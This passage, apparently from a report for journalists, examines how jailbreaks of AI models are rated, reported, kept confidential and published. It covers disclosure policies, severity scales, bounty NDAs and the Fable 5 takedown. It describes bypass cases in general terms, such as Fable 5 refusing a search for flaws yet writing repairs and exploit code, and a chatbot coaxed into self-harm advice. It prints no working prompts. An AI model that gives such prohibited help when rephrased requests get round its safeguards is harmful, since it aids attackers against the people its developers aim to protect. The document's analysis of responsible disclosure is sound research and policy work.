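| Who gains from a public prompt? | Mostly attackers until the block works, and outside checkers | Mostly attackers, for as long as old copies exist |

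The last two rows often lead to different conclusions. A warning that a model's safeguards are weak can help defenders even when the jailbreak prompt would mainly help attackers, and a writer can publish the warning without the prompt.

### Rules written for AI

Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tries to separate the flaws that suit software security rules from those that don't. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible weakness that people widely agree is undesirable, that could soon give malicious users meaningful help, and that has a feasible technical fix. Most weaknesses in a model's safeguards don't meet this definition, but universal jailbreaks and the most severe weaknesses that unlock help with hacking or biological weapons do.

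Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability before the public. If the system is already public, Transluce will usually wait no more than 60 days to disclose the flaw, unless both sides agree to an extension and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix it. Transluce may also warn other developers whose models could have the same weakness, which partly addresses the problem of responsibility.

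Transluce calls most other problems behavioural flaws, including flattery, manipulation and poor handling of mental health. It does not promise developers advance warning of these flaws and decides case by case. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would make the public safer. If a chatbot flatters its users, for instance, immediate publication could help people choose a better one without helping criminals.

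That reasoning works less well for a simple bypass that gets a chatbot to give self-harm advice. Transluce asks whether publication would help "malicious actors", but vulnerable readers are most at risk from the bypass. Transluce could still leave it out under a separate exception for information that would foreseeably do more harm than good.

The same exception specifically mentions open-weight models and allows Transluce to withhold details that would mostly benefit attackers. A universal jailbreak of Osier can't feasibly be fixed on existing copies, so it doesn't quite meet Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability, even though the definition gives universal jailbreaks as an example. The 60-day limit therefore seems to suit hosted models best.

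A company may also lose its advance warning if it has a pattern of retaliating against researchers, or if it has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour (a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith). If Transluce is bound by a confidentiality agreement with a company that gave it special access, it promises only to follow the spirit of its policy, so some serious flaws it finds may not become public within 60 days.

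#### Who decides that a jailbreak is fixed?

Transluce sometimes withholds a few of its attack prompts, even from developers, to check whether a fix works on the broader problem, not just the prompts the developer has seen. This is a good reason to withhold some prompts even when they aren't especially dangerous.

Cattell and colleagues proposed a system they call coordinated flaw disclosure, in which an independent panel would settle disputes over reported flaws. Each company would publish a detailed description of its system's purpose and limits. A user who found an answer outside those limits would submit the input and the output. If the company rejected the report, the user could appeal to the panel, which could examine confidential data that the company didn't want to show its critics.

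The proposal also includes software that automatically reruns accepted reports, because a problem can return in a later model version. Anyone could look up the latest result, which could settle complaints like Dave Kuszmar's about the jailbreak that Anthropic had marked as resolved.

The weak point is that the company writes the description. Cattell and colleagues would let it exclude known problems that it can't or doesn't intend to fix within the next year. In one of their examples, a language model has no protections, and certain attacks through prompts are out of scope. A company could use the same clause to exclude all jailbreaks, because nobody can eliminate them. The panel could still recommend making a serious out-of-scope problem public if it involves a use that has become common.

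British officials have given more modest advice. In a joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute considered how companies could invite reports about their safeguards. According to Professional Security, they discussed both bounty and disclosure programmes, and drew on the institute's experience of judging a public contest to break AI agents.

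Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the officials' main principles. A company should define clearly what counts as a success, deal with the weaknesses it can find itself before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. Even a unique number for each report would help people confirm they are discussing the same jailbreak. The officials warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work and that a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They left open how public such programmes should be, which is the question that matters most to journalists.

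#### The case against private reports

*There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* goes further and rejects private reporting for individual prompts. In prompt injection, an attacker takes control of an AI system by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as a web page. The essay argues that blocking one prompt creates false confidence because another will appear, often on the same day. It recommends that researchers privately report design mistakes in a company's system, but treat individual prompts like malware and share them quickly and publicly.

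This argument is stronger for prompt injection than for jailbreaks, because the likely victims of prompt injection are the system's own users, as they were in the Grok data leak. Those users can act on a public warning, for example by giving the system less access to email or files.

The comparison with malware also supports less openness than it first appears to. As the essay acknowledges, defenders actually share a malware file's hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the file but can't infect a computer. Printing a jailbreak prompt is closer to handing out the malware itself. Sharing a hash of the prompt instead would be much less useful, because changing one word of the prompt would produce a different hash.

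CSET gave another argument for openness. It recommended that people who disclose flaws in machine-learning systems try harder to provide working demonstrations, partly because users may have no other way to tell whether their own version is affected. It thought the risk was fairly low because such attacks were fragile and often failed outside the laboratory, where a change in lighting, for example, can defeat an attack on an image-recognition system. However, the jailbreak that NBC News tried on two open-weight models was not fragile.

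The essay's advice to focus on design is easier to apply to journalism. A newspaper could report that Tamarisk's maker checks users' requests but not the chatbot's answers. Attackers might learn from this too, but readers would learn a fact about the product that stays true after the company blocks one prompt.

### Rating severity

If companies can't eliminate jailbreaks, they have to decide which ones to deal with first. In July 2026, after the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Raters score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores. CNAS had proposed four axes a few days earlier, three of which are similar to Anthropic's.

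| Anthropic's axis | What it measures | What gets a low or high score | Closest CNAS axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | 0 for nothing new, 4 for expert-level help with severe consequences | Unlocks |
| Breadth | How many targets or tasks it works on | 0 if it works on only one software flaw | Universality |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with AI models an attack takes | Higher if the model does more of the work | None |
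| Discoverability | How easily attackers can obtain the technique | 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, full marks if it is public | Diffusion |

CNAS's remaining axis, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out on its own.

Publication affects a jailbreak's rating on Anthropic's scale. The bank letter can't illustrate this because the scale excludes ordinary fraud, so suppose instead that a researcher finds a jailbreak that makes Tamarisk identify serious software flaws that other tools miss. The jailbreak gets points for capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization. It gets zero for discoverability because the researcher has told only the company, so its total is the sum of the other three scores.

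A newspaper then publishes enough for professional testers to work out the technique with ordinary effort. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) places a case like this between the two ends of the discoverability axis, so the total goes up. If the newspaper prints the prompt, the jailbreak gets the maximum score on that axis and the total rises again. The jailbreak may now be in a higher band, even though neither the model nor its answers have changed. One of Anthropic's examples of a critical jailbreak is a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many hacking tasks.

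Publication doesn't always raise the rating. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak stays at CJS-0, however widely it is published. A jailbreak whose total is already in the top band can't be rated any higher either. But reviewers can raise a calculated rating, though not lower it. One reason to do so is that the company has no quick way to block the jailbreak, which would apply to most jailbreaks of open-weight models.

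Counting publicity is reasonable, since a technique that a thousand people know is more urgent than one that two people know. But the rating then mixes how bad a flaw is with how well people have kept it secret. Giving a technique a zero because it is confidential is also risky if it is easy to find, since someone else may find it. Anthropic gives the highest score to techniques so easy to find that they might as well be public, so an easily found technique that a trusted reporter keeps quiet seems to qualify for both zero and the highest score.

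A company could tell a reporter that a low rating shows the story is minor, when the rating is low partly because nobody has published the story yet. Reporters should ask for all four scores and the date of the assessment, since capability gain also falls as other tools improve.

CNAS's diffusion axis is more useful to an editor than Anthropic's discoverability axis. It runs from a single sophisticated team, through moderately capable groups that share methods, to an openly published technique (level 4) and an openly published prompt (level 5). Anthropic's axis gives the top score to any public technique, so it can't distinguish a newspaper that explains the method from one that prints the exact prompt. The ease-of-weaponization score may reflect some of the difference, because a technique that takes skill to reproduce is harder to use.

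It is also possible to leave publicity out entirely. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10 with this formula:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × share of companies affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects affected + 0.3 × danger of the answers)

Each item in the brackets runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a jailbreak works on models from two of five companies (0.4), on a fifth of the models tested (0.2) and on half of the subjects (0.5), and its answers are rated 0.8 for danger. The score is 10 × (0.10 + 0.03 + 0.15 + 0.24), or 5.2. 0DIN's score stays the same after a newspaper prints the prompt, so it describes the jailbreak more consistently but is a poorer guide to how urgently anyone needs to act.

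Software security has had a similar scale for about two decades, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic used as a model. Its history is a reason not to rely on one number. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random, since the score doesn't show whether attackers are using a flaw. The score also leaves out where the flaw is. A jailbreak of a customer service chatbot is much less worrying than the same jailbreak of an AI agent that can change a company's systems.

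The newsletter's author, who helped found a competing scale, also objects to AI companies controlling the ratings of their own models, which is an obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic found in its tests that weaker models could reproduce the work at issue in the Fable 5 dispute, so that jailbreak would probably get a low score for capability gain on Anthropic's own scale. The score might be right, but the same score from an outside body would be more convincing.

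In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed another CVSS-style system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A shared scale would make jailbreaks of different companies' models easier to compare, but the forum's members would still have a stake in the results.

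## Where can a jailbreak be reported, and on what terms?

A company can rate and block only the jailbreaks it knows about. As of the end of 2026, someone who finds one can submit it to a company's bug bounty, email an open disclosure address, press a feedback button inside the chatbot, or go to an outside body such as CERT/CC. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that help with biological weapons, but they require confidentiality. Someone who finds a jailbreak that helps with ordinary fraud is freer to talk about it, but may struggle to find anyone at the company whose job is to read the report.

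### What five companies accept

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems but excluded jailbreaks. The bounty pays for reports of some attacks on users, such as text that takes over a person's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI may also make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a clear fix.

OpenAI runs a separate, private programme for universal jailbreaks in biology. In July, it made the programme ongoing and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The NDA for an earlier round covered "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications" (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). Read literally, that includes even the fact that a jailbreak exists, which is level 1 on the scale of detail.

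Anthropic has several routes for reporting, with very different terms. Under a policy dated 7 May 2026, it pays for reports of flaws in its infrastructure and code but not for jailbreaks. It invites anyone who finds a jailbreak to email enough detail for its staff to reproduce it. Anthropic also supports researchers' right to publish flaws, but asks them to wait for its written confirmation, and the policy sets no limit on how long that may take. These publication terms seem to be written for software flaws, so it isn't clear whether they apply to a jailbreak sent by email.

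Anthropic runs an invitation-only bounty for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), the company offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of classifiers it had not yet released. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants may not disclose any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without express consent.

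The terms for reporting hacking jailbreaks are almost the reverse. In July 2026 Anthropic opened a programme for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit without signing an NDA, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

Google started a bug bounty for its AI products in October 2025, with rewards of up to $20,000, but excluded jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google wants people to report those through the feedback tools inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, they got no acknowledgement after clicking "thumbs down" and found nowhere to explain how a jailbreak worked. Google also has a form for reporting illegal content, but doesn't promise to act on reports.

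Meta and SpaceXAI, the company formerly called xAI, also exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. SpaceXAI directs people to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper emailed that address about a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and included partly redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

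| Route | Jailbreaks accepted | NDA | May the finder publish? | May the finder tell other companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology programme | Universal ones in biology | Yes | Only with consent | Unclear |
| Anthropic, weapons bounty | Universal ones for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Yes | Only with consent | Unclear |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 programme | Those that help with hacking | No | Yes, once both sides agree the timing | Yes |
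| Anthropic, email | Any, unpaid | None mentioned | Probably, after written confirmation | Yes |
| Google, feedback tools | Bad answers, with no space for the method | None mentioned | No known terms | No known terms |
| Meta | Excluded from its programme | – | – | – |
| SpaceXAI, email | "Model issues", unpaid | None mentioned | No known terms | No known terms |

Few of these routes would suit the freelance tester with the bank-scam prompt. If Tamarisk's maker had Anthropic's rules, the fake letter would fall outside the weapons bounty. It probably wouldn't qualify for the hacking programme either, because Anthropic excludes ordinary fraud from the scope of its hacking classifiers. The tester could still report it to the general email address.

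### Why companies exclude jailbreaks or keep them confidential

Google argues that a bounty is meant for security flaws and abuse, and is the wrong format for problems with a model's answers. It has also given two more specific reasons. One is that a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session", which makes sense for a rude or embarrassing answer, but not when the user wants help hurting somebody else. The other is that a complete fix may be impossible. That is a fair objection to paying for every new wording of an old trick, but a weaker reason for having no proper inbox, because a company can still block the reported technique.

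Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, in a version that predates the 2025 bounty, also excluded harmful uses that were already possible with other tools. This exclusion is roughly a test of uplift and would filter out many trivial reports.

The volume of reports is a growing problem too. In October 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a flood of AI-generated submissions had led Google to pause its bounty for open-source software. Jailbreaks are at least as easy to produce in bulk, so an open programme that paid for all of them might soon receive more than it could read.

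The companies have explained their confidentiality rules less fully. Anthropic wants to coordinate the timing of publication to prevent harm to its services, customers and others, and it limits one bounty to invited testers so it can give them prompt feedback. OpenAI requires an NDA in its July announcement but gives no reason. Some reasons are easy to guess. Testers may see unreleased defences, and a successful report on biological weapons contains an answer that nobody should circulate.

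These are good reasons to keep the prompt and the answer secret, perhaps permanently. They don't explain why a tester should be barred from saying, after the fix, that the jailbreak existed and how long the company took to block it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about hacking than about weapons because it faced more outside pressure over hacking, when the US government forced it to withdraw Fable 5. The timing fits that explanation, but answers about biology may also stay dangerous for longer than most hacking advice, which would justify some of the difference.

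### How typical are these companies?

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, drawn from lists kept by the market research firm Gartner. They looked for each company's policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines. They found no public channel for reporting any kind of flaw at 96 of the companies (36%). Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI problems in their policies.

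The 36% figure is too pessimistic for anyone who has jailbroken a famous chatbot, because only 8% of the companies that provide AI models had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of those that sell data science platforms. But a company with a channel may not accept jailbreak reports. Of the eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaks, eight excluded them.

By contrast, every policy that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports about it, and nine out of ten accepted reports about techniques for copying a company's model. Companies seem keener to hear about threats to their customers or their own property than about a model that helps someone harm a stranger. Eleven policies is a small sample, however, and Piao and colleagues studied what companies had written by August 2025, not how their staff handled reports. They rated Meta among the nine companies most supportive of AI reports.

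### Telling several companies at once

When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the first company to hear of it has little reason to warn its competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks finders to report such a flaw separately to each affected organisation. That is better than forbidding them to tell other companies, but it gives them a lot of work.

CERT/CC can do some of this work. On 25 April 2025, it published a notice on two jailbreaks that Dave Kuszmar and Jacob Liddle had reported. According to the notice, CERT/CC contacted Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March (50 days before publication), Meta on 18 March (38 days) and X on 8 April (17 days). The notice also lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but doesn't record whether or when Microsoft was notified.

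The notice mentions statements from various affected companies but includes only DeepSeek's. DeepSeek called the problem a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its safeguards. The notice lists the other six companies' status as "unknown" and includes no statements from them. It shows that the companies had a chance to respond, but not which companies fixed anything.

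As a first step towards making reports like this easier to send, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and several databases of AI failures. Three of the 12 let people report anonymously, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. Their forms had between seven and 53 fields. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had already gone public or planned to, although the people who handle reports told the researchers they need to know this to decide what is urgent.

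Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Some security researchers among them tested early versions of the new form by reporting real flaws they had already found. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted more detail. For example, a developer may need to know which version of Claude a jailbreak works on and through which product.

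The result is a free, open-source tool. The finder answers questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, and the answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are compulsory. The finder can download the finished report and send it privately, or have the tool send it to the developers, government agencies, databases and coordinators they choose, including CERT/CC. By default the tool keeps no copy, so there is no central collection of working jailbreaks for someone to steal.

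For Osier, this could be more useful than writing to the maker alone, because Hugging Face, a large host of open-weight models, helped develop the tool. A host can warn people who download the model.

FLARE-AI can deliver a report but can't make anyone act on it. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads people to report more flaws or companies to respond faster. The people they consulted were mostly from North America and Europe.

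### The proposal for a clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to permanent secrecy partly because embargoes in software security end after a few months and, until then, let finders warn others who are affected. The bounty NDAs leave it unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to OpenAI may also warn Google. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, wonders why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

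They also object to companies judging their own work, often by rules that a finder who disagrees can't see. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for companies and governments. He says even his well-connected team has trouble, because companies listen but dispute how serious its findings are and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

The pair also suggest that a company may prefer not to acknowledge a report because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue it for negligence later. This is plausible, but understaffing would explain an unanswered email just as well.

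They want companies to make four changes soon:

- limit NDAs to full prompts and harmful answers, so that finders can describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable wait, and can warn governments and other affected companies at any time
- publish the rules for judging severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert
- accept reports all year and for many kinds of harm
- share jailbreaks and defences with one another regularly.

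The first change would let finders publish at levels 1 and 2 of the scale of detail, and probably level 3, while levels 4 and 5 stayed private. That would meet most of the companies' legitimate concerns. The Frontier Model Forum has already arranged an agreement that lets its members share such information, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how much the members use it.

One longer-term proposal is an independent clearing house. It would check finders' identities, grade each jailbreak by a common standard, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the finder publish and pay them a reward from a company-funded pool. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

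The clearing house would save people from reporting the same jailbreak five times, and its figures on fixes would be new. But it would have to keep at least some working prompts to grade them, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. Identity checks would put off people who want to stay anonymous, and automatic notice to government bodies would probably put off hobbyists who fear losing a model they like. The companies funding it could also influence the grades, unless someone else appointed the graders.

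### Legal risks for testers

Testing a jailbreak usually breaks the company's terms of service, because a tester has to ask for forbidden content to find out whether the safeguards work. The most likely penalty is a suspended account, which can be serious for someone who needs the account for work and stops the tester from checking a fix. The company could in theory also sue for breach of contract.

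Criminal charges look much less likely for someone who types prompts into their own account. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without permission or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that people don't exceed their access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose, but it left open whether a contract can set the limits of access. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but it defined this as work on security flaws, and many companies insist that a jailbreak isn't a security flaw.

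In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group under the hacking law, copyright law and other laws, accusing it of getting round the safeguards on Microsoft's image-making service. The group had allegedly used keys stolen from paying customers, so the case is a poor guide to the risk for a tester with a legitimate account. Britain's Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act 1990 without a specific defence for good-faith research.

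US copyright law bans people from bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions. In the 2024 round, supporters asked for one that would let researchers bypass the protections on generative AI models to study bias and other harmful behaviour. The Librarian refused that October on the advice of the Copyright Office, which found that supporters had not shown that this ban was the real obstacle. The harms they described came mostly from companies' terms of service and power to close accounts. The refusal left researchers without the certainty they wanted, but it didn't make jailbreak research illegal.

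Images and video carry a separate risk. Longpre and colleagues warn that possessing child sexual abuse material can be a crime, even if an AI system made it and the person saved it as evidence. Few reporting systems give guidance on this. FLARE-AI doesn't accept such reports and tells people which authorities to contact. A company can't waive criminal law, so its promises can't protect a tester from prosecution.

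### Safe harbours, and whether they cover journalists

In March 2024 hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts. Some policies now protect testers through a safe harbour. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. In January 2026 HackerOne, the platform that runs Anthropic's bounties, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can choose to adopt.

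Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its policy, but reserves the sole right to decide whether someone acted in good faith. The promise doesn't mention account suspensions. It covers people who look for "vulnerabilities", but the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, so a tester who emails a jailbreak can't be sure of protection.

Journalists are in an even weaker position. Anthropic's policy does not exclude them by name, but under it the company presumes good faith only if people test for the "sole purpose" of finding flaws and reporting them to the company. A reporter who tests Claude for a story has another purpose. The reporter would also need Anthropic's permission before revealing that the flaw exists, which few editors would accept. OpenAI's biology programme would be worse, because its NDA would probably prevent the story altogether. None of the five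 companies seems to offer a safe harbour written for the press.

This may matter less in practice. NBC News told OpenAI about its tests and then published the results, apparently without legal trouble. A company that sued a national news outlet over such a story would draw more attention to the flaw. A freelance journalist without a legal department is less protected, and can lose an account as easily as anyone else.

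A source who has signed an NDA takes most of the risk in talking to a reporter, because the source could lose a reward or face a lawsuit. The reporter hasn't signed the NDA and isn't bound by it, but in some places a reporter who knowingly persuades someone to break a contract can also be sued. It helps to ask early whether the source reported the jailbreak through a bounty, and exactly what they agreed to keep secret.

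## What does the public lose when the details stay secret?

When a jailbreak stays confidential, most people have to take someone's word for how serious it is. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models because of a bypass described in an unpublished report. The government, Anthropic and an outside expert who had read the report described it very differently, and nobody else could tell who was right.

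### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. A small group of partners got Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon got Fable 5 to give information they thought its safeguards should have blocked. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a White House call about something else, and officials encouraged him to take it to the treasury secretary.

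Other accounts make this sound less accidental. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon called officials to share its findings and at least five other companies also called. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon has declined to discuss it.

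On 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source close to the company. That evening the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day, after 19 days offline.

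### Three accounts of the same report

The government presented the bypass as serious and Anthropic as careless. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the risk and refused to fix it. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the officials' most alarming claim, that the bypass gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model.

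Lutnick's letter gave a broader reason. He feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. Albergotti's source said officials suspected that a China-linked group already had access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this with it.

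Anthropic denied refusing to fix anything. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It said it had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass.

The third account came from Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer, whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had given several Claude models code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a request to look for security problems but complied with a request for repairs. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris did not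 consider this a bypass, because defenders need a model to do this kind of work.

She was well qualified to judge, and she told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic had chosen her, and she opposed the export controls on principle. The administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), although she also sat on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Her review therefore did little to persuade the people it most needed to convince.

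One of her predictions was partly wrong. She wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defence. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it does weaken the model for defence, as she predicted.

### What could outsiders check?

Anthropic published a fuller account on 30 June, when the controls ended. Amazon does not seem to have released its report.

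| Question | What outsiders had while Fable 5 was offline | What they had afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| What did the technique produce? | Conflicting descriptions from officials, Anthropic and Moussouris | Anthropic's admission that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw |
| Could other models do the same? | Claims that they could, with few details | The names of eight models that, according to Anthropic, could produce the same code |
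| Did the new safeguard work? | Nothing to test | Anthropic's figure of over 99%, and a live model to try |
| Had a China-linked group got access? | A suspicion from an unnamed source | No public evidence either way |
| What had Anthropic promised the government? | A mention of commitments, late in June | Three general promises |

The most interesting addition is the exploit code, which Anthropic had not mentioned on 12 June. Moussouris had written only about scripts that tested repairs. These could be the same thing, since a common way to test a repair is to try the attack and see whether it fails. But calling the script exploit code makes it sound like a weapon rather than routine maintenance. Someone who had the script could have judged which description was fairer.

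Moussouris included the exact wording of the requests in her post, and news outlets repeated it within days, but this did not settle the dispute. Outsiders could not try the wording on Fable 5 while the model was offline. They also lacked the test files, the model's answers, the number of attempts and a record of how much the researchers had done by hand, all of which would have been more useful to newspaper readers than the prompt.

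Members of Congress had the same problem. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick 12 sets of questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026). They asked who had evaluated the model, whether other public models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to respond, but they did not ask for the prompt. They offered to meet in a classified setting if necessary.

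The government also kept its order and legal reasoning private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argued that this left the industry and the public uninformed about the threat. In the settlement, according to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for its models and report malicious activity. *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty*, by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that the detailed terms remain undisclosed and that the government may reimpose the controls if it thinks Anthropic has broken them. Businesses that depend on Fable 5 therefore can't tell what might take the model offline again.

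### The argument for scrutiny

People who want more openness argue that AI companies make public claims about safety and judge how serious their own failures are, and that users and lawmakers rely on those claims and judgments. If so, people outside the companies should be able to check them.

Anthropic said in its June statement that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards and found them much more effective than those of any earlier model. It also said that nobody could yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a single jailbreak doesn't prove the company wrong. To test its claim about effectiveness, outsiders need to know how much a jailbreak unlocks and how hard it was to find.

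Companies mostly assess their own failures. Anthropic judged the Amazon technique to be minor, chose the outside reader, ran the comparison with other models and later drafted a severity scale. Government institutes do some independent testing, but the public doesn't always get their results directly. Anthropic reported that CAISI, the US testing centre, had tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This finding favoured Anthropic, and it would have been more convincing in a report published by CAISI with the test results.

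Public standards can make it easier to question how a company grades a jailbreak, even when the jailbreak itself stays secret. In July, Anthropic listed which kinds of hacking help its classifiers were meant to block. It classed fixing simple or already identified flaws as benign, but put developing exploits in a high-risk category that it expected to block. Yet the company had described the Amazon technique as involving only routine defensive work, even though the model had produced exploit code in one case. There may be a good explanation, such as the code being trivial or the researchers having done most of the work. But with the July list, readers can see an apparent conflict that needs explaining, which they could not have seen from the June statement alone.

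The claim about reliance is also sound. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, few of whom could test it themselves. Lawmakers had to rely on officials as well as the company to judge whether the government had acted reasonably, so the case for scrutiny applies as much to a government that restricts a model as to the company that sells it.

Someone independent should therefore see the evidence, but it doesn't follow that everyone should. Publishing the full details is easier to defend if the company denies the problem and no trustworthy outsider can get access.

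### Did the exact method have to be public?

Several cases from 2025 and 2026 suggest that coverage can have consequences without including instructions for a jailbreak. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, and Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the day after the story appeared. Reuters had an internal document, so it didn't need a jailbreak to show what the rules allowed.

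In January 2026, after widespread coverage of Grok making sexualised pictures of real women and children, Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X, the social network where users were posting them. X restricted the tool within days. Ashley St. Clair, one of the women depicted, sued xAI the same week. Grok had done what users asked, often in public posts, so there was no secret method to protect. The evidence was the pictures and the harm they did to people, and an article could explain both without repeating anyone's request.

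The Fable 5 coverage also led to an inquiry of a kind, since the four House members cited public reporting in their letter. But Anthropic would probably have trained the new classifier even without newspaper coverage, because it had Amazon's report and was under heavy government pressure. It is also hard to credit journalism with the fix for the self-harm prompts that the Northeastern researchers reported, since the companies had blocked them by the time the Los Angeles Times story came out.

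These cases show that the people who have to act usually need different evidence than readers do. A company's engineers need the prompt, an investigator may need the company's records, and a court needs evidence of harm. The cases can't show how often vague coverage fails, because they all led to some change, and stories that changed nothing are easier to forget.

### Why a story without evidence can mislead

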